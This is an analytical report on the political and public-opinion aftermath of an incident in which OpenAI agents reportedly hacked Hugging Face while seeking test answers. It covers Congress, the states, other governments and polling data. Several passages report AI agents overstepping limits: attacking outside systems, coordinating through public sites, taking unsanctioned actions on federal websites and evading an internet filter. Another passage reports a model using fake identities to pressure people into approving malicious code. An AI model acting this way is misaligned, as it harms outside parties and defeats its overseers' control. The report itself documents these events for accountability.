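A week later, on 9 September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI faces US Senate probe into Hugging Face hack* reports that he called the company "reckless" for continuing its tests after it had detected rogue behaviour. The same day, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote that the agents had also used public websites to coordinate, and that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its failures. Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September.

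That same day, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules. The rules would require written notice whenever a model gets around security controls, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI also backed four California bills on independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, protections for young people and biological threats.

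By mid-September, John Kennedy, a Republican senator, was about to introduce another kill switch bill. Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligence, and he arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September with a researcher who had investigated the breach. Senator Hawley had a bipartisan bill on AI safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reports that members of both parties expected none of these bills to advance. Warner explained that "we never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." He said this eight weeks after OpenAI's admission, so he evidently did not consider the breach such a moment.

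Part of the reason was timing. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the November elections was already "essentially shut". Another part was an older dispute over state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on oversight of the most powerful models, would originally have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a revised outline that would let states keep stronger rules, but the new bill text had not appeared by the end of the month. Lieu says he would reject any bill that bars states from exceeding the federal standard.

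The White House did much less. An official said on 23 July that the President's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation. President Trump's order on AI oversight, which is voluntary for developers, came in June, before the breach.

State officials were more forceful. By September, 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve evidence, and 42 attorneys general had opened a broader investigation. Eight states also cited the breach in lawsuits they filed in October.

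### Europe, Britain and China

The European Commission gained the strongest legal powers on 2 August, a date the AI Act had set long before the breach. It can now inspect general-purpose AI models, fine their makers and require them to withdraw a model from the EU market. The Next Web's report on OpenAI's reply to Congress described the withdrawal power but mentioned no use of it against the company. Ordering a withdrawal would have made little sense anyway, because the research model was not on the market in Europe or anywhere else.

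Britain's main contribution was evidence from its AI Security Institute, which disclosed in early August that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken 19 unsanctioned actions during its hacking tests. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models in the Hugging Face breach. These findings suggested that the breach was part of a problem that extended beyond OpenAI. Meta also disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after a testing company set up the test incorrectly.

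China first became involved by accident, when Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to analyse the attack. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) points out the irony of an American company turning to Chinese software after an American model attacked it. This reliance complicates accounts that describe AI only as a race between the two countries.

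In late September, Trump and Xi Jinping met and agreed to share information on the dangers of AI and to coordinate efforts to keep it safe. The Associated Press reported the agreement alongside OpenAI's troubles but did not say that they had caused it. The agreement was far short of a treaty, and Trump soon told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China and intended to stay there.

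### The September incidents

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. At the Department of Education, agents found keys that software developers use to request government data, but gathered only public information. In another case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Both agencies said they had found no harm. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into the Department of Education's site. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

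Hours later the company said it had paused training of its latest models because an agent in training had got past an internet filter on 20 September. Training resumed on 1 October.

The September pause came faster than the August one and was broader, since it was not limited to reinforcement learning. It was also out of proportion to the harm, because the agent had reached nothing more sensitive than a public chatbot. If staff had been getting used to such failures, they should have reacted less strongly to the smaller one. At least at OpenAI, people seem to have become less tolerant of these failures over the summer.

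OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. By then it had published six other reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour and set up a procedure for tracking and disclosing such cases. Altman said on the day of the disclosure that the Hugging Face breach was still the most severe event the company had seen.

### Did the warning shot work?

Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) appeared the day after the company's admission, and OpenAI later used the phrase "warning shot" too. The table lists the main reactions, with delays counted from 21 July.

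| Reaction | Who acted | Delay | Binding? | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to tool use by top models in research | OpenAI | None to speak of | No | The systems that the agents had escaped |
| AI Kill Switch Act introduced | Two House members | 2 days | Only if it passes | Models with paying customers |
| Two-week halt to some reinforcement learning | OpenAI | Probably within 2 weeks | No | Models intended for release |
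| Letter with 23 questions | 29 House Democrats | 20 days | No | Logs and explanations |
| Hawley's inquiry | Senate subcommittee | 50 days | Not without a subpoena | OpenAI's conduct |
| Agreement to share information | United States and China | About 9 weeks | No enforcement reported | Dangers of AI in general |

The companies' reactions support the view that the warning worked. OpenAI gave up weeks of training while competing with other developers, some of which disclosed failures of their own. The leading companies signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which called for coordinated control over the speed of development. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* welcomed the letter as a major landmark for groups that had long campaigned for a slowdown. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the industry must slow down, and Altman and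 Elon Musk agreed. Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's former chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had never seen an industry ask for regulation like this.

Axios observed in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that the companies had settled on the milder word "pacing". Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the creation of uncontrollable AI, told Axios that people would need "more than a unilateral temporary pause" to stay in charge. In his view, the breach led to voluntary measures that a company can reverse as soon as they become inconvenient, and did not change the law.

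More than four months after the disclosure, none of the federal bills discussed here had become law, which supports his point. But "voluntary" may be slightly too strong. OpenAI has been rewriting its safety framework, and if the new version includes the new monitoring rules, California may be able to enforce some of them under SB 53.

OpenAI's own policy explains the restrictions on Astra well, since its framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level, which Astra may have reached. The policy does not explain the halt immediately after the breach, more than two weeks before the decision about Astra, or the September pause, which followed a failure of containment. Using the policy was also not routine, as Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety.

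The breach seems to have led one company to act differently, and it changed what several others said. This is evidence against the idea that people would explain the incident away. It only partly supports the idea that incidents force action, because Congress had bipartisan bills available within days and passed none of them. The short time before the elections is a legitimate reason for not acting, but it will no longer apply in 2027.

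The expectation that the response would go to the wrong place was more accurate than it may seem. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for full details of the attack and $100 million of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI gave his company access to its more capable hacking tools. These are reasonable things for a victim to want, and they also increase demand for the technology that attacked it. But the pauses and the Kill Switch Act targeted the models themselves, and the espionage campaign had not led to measures of that kind.

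### Compared with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* predicted that a scandal of this kind would bring subpoenas, foreign demands for a pause and a joint committee of company leaders and officials. In reality, Congress sent letters and held a hearing. As the scenario also predicted, members of both parties took an interest, but Congress passed no legislation.

The scenario was less accurate about the White House. Its fictional administration takes more control over the leading company, whereas Trump's monitored the situation and rejected measures to slow AI development. The real leading developer asked for compulsory rules, but in the scenario the companies that push for regulation are OpenBrain's weaker rivals.

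Some of the difference comes from the event itself. OpenAI's agents were trying to get test answers, and the company disclosed its part within a day of discovering it. In the story, Agent-4's sabotage becomes public through a leak. The event would have been much closer to the story if a leak had shown that OpenAI's managers understood the warnings of late May and carried on. OpenAI's account instead describes people who did not know what another team had seen. Casar and his colleagues asked for the logs partly to check this account.

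The scenario and the real events differ more clearly in the government's role in deciding whether to continue. In *AI 2027*, officials sit on the committee that votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. OpenAI said in September that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", with "we" referring to the company.

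## Did public opinion move?

During OpenAI's training pause in late September 2026, 64% of American adults told pollsters that AI was developing too fast. In Gallup's poll for the same month, 1% named computers or technology as the country's most important problem. Both figures can be right because the first measures people's opinion of AI when a pollster raises it, while the second measures its salience, or how high it ranks among their worries.

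The 64% comes from a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, the polling centre of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

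Respondents rated each goal separately and could call all of them important, so a high rating for AI doesn't necessarily mean they saw it as an urgent priority. About as many wanted the government to protect workers, and most also gave high ratings to growing the economy and limiting environmental harm. Gallup's respondents, by contrast, have to think of a problem themselves, and most name only one.

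### Gallup's "most important problem" question

Each month, Gallup telephones a random sample of adults and asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories afterwards. Some people name more than one problem, so the July 2026 figures add up to 133%.

The category closest to AI is "Advancement of computers/technology", which is broad enough to include a complaint about smartphones. It may also miss some worries about AI, since a lorry driver who expects to lose his job to a self-driving truck might answer "jobs".

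From November 2025 to September 2026, the category was at 1% in four months (December, April, August and September) and below 0.5% in the other seven, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem* and an earlier set of results from Gallup (2026). The July interviews ended on the 19th, two days before OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so the admission could not have affected the answers until August.

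The August figure may not be a response to the breach. The category made the same move in December 2025, just after Anthropic disclosed the Chinese espionage campaign, then dropped back in January and made the move again in April. Rounding may also exaggerate these changes, because in a sample of 1,200, one person can make the difference between "below 0.5%" and "1%".

Sampling error is a bigger problem. Gallup (2026) gave a margin of 4 points for its July sample of 1,200, but that applies to answers near 50%. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 0.6 points when *p* is 1%. Gallup's weighting widens this by a factor of roughly 1.4, to about 0.8 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.8%. The poll could not detect a doubling from 0.5% to 1%.

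The poll could have detected a large jump in concern, but there wasn't one. The concern didn't obviously show up in another category either. The share of respondents naming unemployment was 1% in July, 2% in August and 1% in September, and the share naming national security stayed at 1% throughout. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% inflation, 10% immigration and 7% the war in the Middle East.

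The forecasts in *AI 2027* and those related to it are for next year, so it is too early to score them. In a sample of 1,200, the present figure of 1% means that about 12 people named AI. Reaching the AI Futures Project's 4% would take about 36 more, and reaching the 20% in the scenario after the leaked memo would take about 228 more. In September 2026, 20% would have put AI second, behind poor leadership, whereas AI ranks first in the story. Ajeya Cotra's forecast of 2% for December 2026 is too close to the present 1% for the poll to test.

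### Attitudes since 2023

Public opinion of AI has become more negative over the past year, returning to about where it was in 2023, the year of the Bing Sydney incident. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on an annual survey, run with Bentley University, that asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. The share choosing "more harm" was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

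Public hostility to AI fell between 2023 and 2025, even though those years included Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death. This is some evidence against the view that alarming incidents gradually turn the public against AI. The incident may have slowed the fall, but the annual figures can't show whether it did.

Hostility to AI among adults under 30 rose from 30% in 2023, below the level for the country as a whole, to 47% by 2026, above it. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the same trend in Pew Research Center surveys, where about half of all adults are more concerned than excited about AI.

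The level of concern that polls measure depends a good deal on wording. Research!America (2026), a group that campaigns for medical research, asks people to choose between a statement about AI's potential to improve life and one about its risks, "such as job loss, loss of privacy, or data abuse". The share choosing the risks rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026. Because the risk statement mentions job loss, some of that rise may reflect worry about work.

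Worry about AI's effect on jobs has grown. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% of adults in March 2026 thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. In Gallup's survey with Bentley, the share expecting fewer jobs over the next ten years rose from 73% to 79% in a year. A smaller share of workers fear losing their own jobs, but *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that this share had also risen, by seven points in a year to 27%.

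*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that people also became more negative about AI while using it more. Familiarity has evidently not reassured them as a group, even though regular users tend to be more positive than people who never use it.

### Polls just before and after an incident

An annual survey cannot show in which month people changed their minds. To find that out, a pollster has to ask the same question shortly before and shortly after an incident, which happens mostly by luck.

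Most of the earlier incidents lack comparable polls from before and after. A month after Grok's antisemitic posts, 36% of respondents to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) thought the drawbacks of AI for society outweighed its benefits, and 25% thought the reverse. Without a matching poll from June 2025, we can't tell whether the posts changed opinion.

The Hugging Face breach is the case best covered by polls, because several pollsters were asking in 2026 whether AI was moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports results from February. YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of development in early May. It asked a slightly different question, whether AI is "advancing too quickly", at the end of the month (YouGov) and again four days after OpenAI's admission (YouGov). The last column of the table leaves out people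 who gave no opinion, because some versions of the question had far more of them than others.

| Interviews in 2026 | Pollster | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| 9–11 May | YouGov | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| 29 May–1 June | YouGov | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| 25–27 July | YouGov | 63% | 24% | 2% | 71% |
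| 24–28 September | AP-NORC | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

The May figures show that wording can produce a false trend. Most of the difference between the 71% of early May and the 63% of late July comes from whether people could say they were not sure, so it is weak evidence that the breach made people more relaxed.

YouGov asked the same question in late May and late July, so those are the fair polls to compare. The share who thought AI was advancing too quickly went from 65% to 63%. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3.3 points, which makes the margin on the difference about 4.7 points. The breach could therefore have raised the figure by as much as 3 points without the polls showing it, but a rise of 10 points is very unlikely.

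This is decent evidence that the breach did not quickly change the public's view of the pace of AI, but it has two limits. Four days may be too short for a technical story to reach most people, and the question doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Someone who thought in May that AI was moving a bit too fast and was badly frightened in July would have given YouGov the same answer both times.

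The September evidence is more confusing. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* suggests that opinion did shift that month. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of public warnings about AI and came just after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown. If concern did rise, the cause may have been famous people saying they were worried about the incident two months earlier.

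AP-NORC's interviews began the day before OpenAI disclosed the government website incidents and its training pause, and ended three days after the disclosure, which makes it hard to separate these causes. AP-NORC's 64% is close to other pollsters' earlier figures, but it is lower than theirs when only people with an opinion are counted. This doesn't prove that concern fell, because AP-NORC recruits its respondents differently from YouGov and far more of AP-NORC's respondents chose "too slow".

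The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm to others". If he is right, people who have noticed the Hugging Face breach may still care more about hackers and fraudsters than about agents that escape from tests.

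The national average can also stay steady while two groups move in opposite directions. In YouGov's poll of late May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. In late July the gap was 12 points, and in AP-NORC's September survey it was 22. President Trump had by then called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and some Republicans may have come to agree with him while Democrats became more worried.

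The evidence for this is thin. The samples for each party are small, the September figure comes from a different pollster, and YouGov had found a gap of 9 points in early May. But it fits a remark by Ognyanova, one of the researchers, in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) that overall confidence had barely moved while the two parties' supporters had switched places. If this shift continued, it would matter because legislators find it much harder to pass a law on an issue that divides the parties. In the Rutgers survey, majorities in both parties still wanted strict regulation (62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans).

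### Data centres, electricity and jobs

The fastest change in American opinion on AI during 2026 was the rise in opposition to local data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,241 people in February or March and again between 16 June and 19 July. According to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition from 31% to 44%. Among Republicans, total opposition rose from 39% to 54%.

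Over the same four months, the share of people who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. So people turned against data centres before OpenAI had admitted to anything, and their opinion of AI did not measurably worsen.

In the summer survey, 60% of heavy AI users opposed a local data centre, compared with 64% of people who had not used AI in the past month. People can use AI every day and still not want a data centre near their home. Local opposition is therefore an imperfect measure of backlash against AI, though a blocked data centre slows AI development whatever the neighbours' reasons were.

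Electricity bills are one plausible reason. In the spring survey, 38% of respondents expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs, 14% expected a good effect, and a quarter were unsure. In the summer, 48% expected harm to the environment. Distrust of large companies is another plausible reason. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a poll in which 52% of voters considered Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, up from 35% in 2019. Most of those polled also opposed data centres.

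Fear for jobs is the strongest candidate for a general cause of hostility to AI, because it is both widespread and growing. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% expected AI to be bad for employment and 12% expected it to be good. The rise in Quinnipiac's figures was complete by March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face breach. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) cites a February poll in which 45% expected AI to have a negative effect on the economy and 17% a positive one. The breach does not readily explain the public's hostility in the autumn of 2026, because the public was already so hostile in the winter.

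Some specific fears match real incidents. Annenberg found that 61% expected AI to be bad for children's safety online, and 69% for personal privacy. Years of lawsuits over chatbots and teenagers may well have contributed to the first figure. But Annenberg asked about children only once, and parents worried about the internet long before chatbots.

Protests and violence are harder to interpret than polls because they don't show whether millions of other people have changed their minds. A march shows how strongly its participants feel, and an attack may show only what one person was prepared to do. Neither can be counted as a reaction to an incident without knowing what angered the people involved. A crowd outside a data centre, for example, may be protesting about water, noise or electric bills.

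### AI in the midterm elections

Ortutay and Sanders reported that data centres were prominent in several major races before the November 2026 elections. AI had been less prominent in earlier campaigns, and data centres were the AI issue that candidates could most easily connect to a voter's own town.

Most voters were focused on issues other than AI. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that their top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. A few days earlier, YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reported that inflation, the leading issue for four years, was more important to people than ever.

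Neither party had an advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. Most respondents, 67%, disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to the Associated Press that he was letting companies do whatever they wanted. Disapproval of a president tends to spread across issues, though, so some of the 67% may dislike everything he does.

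The Democrats' victory in the House is therefore weak evidence of what voters think about AI. It may still help Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, even if hardly anyone voted with AI in mind.

Voters had strong opinions but gave the issue low priority, which was convenient for the legislators who let the bills of 2026 lapse. Most voters would have approved of a law, but very few were likely to punish anyone for failing to pass one. Campaigns against data centres are different because local officials know exactly which voters live next to the site.

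The public was still hostile to AI in the last weeks of the campaign, when ABC News published *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) on 21 October. A month earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they were optimistic about its use in science. Annenberg's respondents were similarly optimistic about medicine, with 57% expecting AI to help research and 16% expecting it to do harm.

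### What would show that an incident changed minds

To show convincingly that an incident moved public opinion, a pollster would need to ask the same question just before and just after it and find a change too large to be sampling error. The change should be larger among people who had heard about the incident, and it should last more than a week or two. There should also be no other obvious cause, such as a wave of layoffs or a president's speech.

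YouGov's polls of May and July come closest to testing whether the Hugging Face breach moved public opinion. They meet the first condition and show no rise. Annenberg's survey is better designed because it reinterviewed the same people and could measure how each person's views had changed, but its last interviews took place two days before OpenAI's admission. Gallup asks its question every month and would eventually detect a lasting change if it was large.

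The Rutgers survey offers another way to check. Its researchers questioned 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August, and OpenAI made its admission during that period. Comparing people who answered before 21 July with those who answered afterwards would be something like an experiment, since nobody knew the news was coming. The two groups might still differ in other ways, because early respondents are often somewhat different from late ones, and the sample was not random.

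A survey experiment avoids that problem. Researchers would give a random half of respondents a short account of the breach and the other half an unrelated news story, then ask everyone the same questions. Any difference beyond chance would be due to the account. None of the polls described here used this design.

Even a good experiment would answer only part of the question, because it shows how people respond when they read about an incident with some attention, and many people never do. Rutgers asked its respondents whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. They got 48% right on average, slightly worse than guessing, and daily users of AI got 49%. An account of the breach that explained the test, the missing safeguards and the agents' messages to one another might change such people's views a lot, in either direction, but that would not show how the headline had affected opinion.
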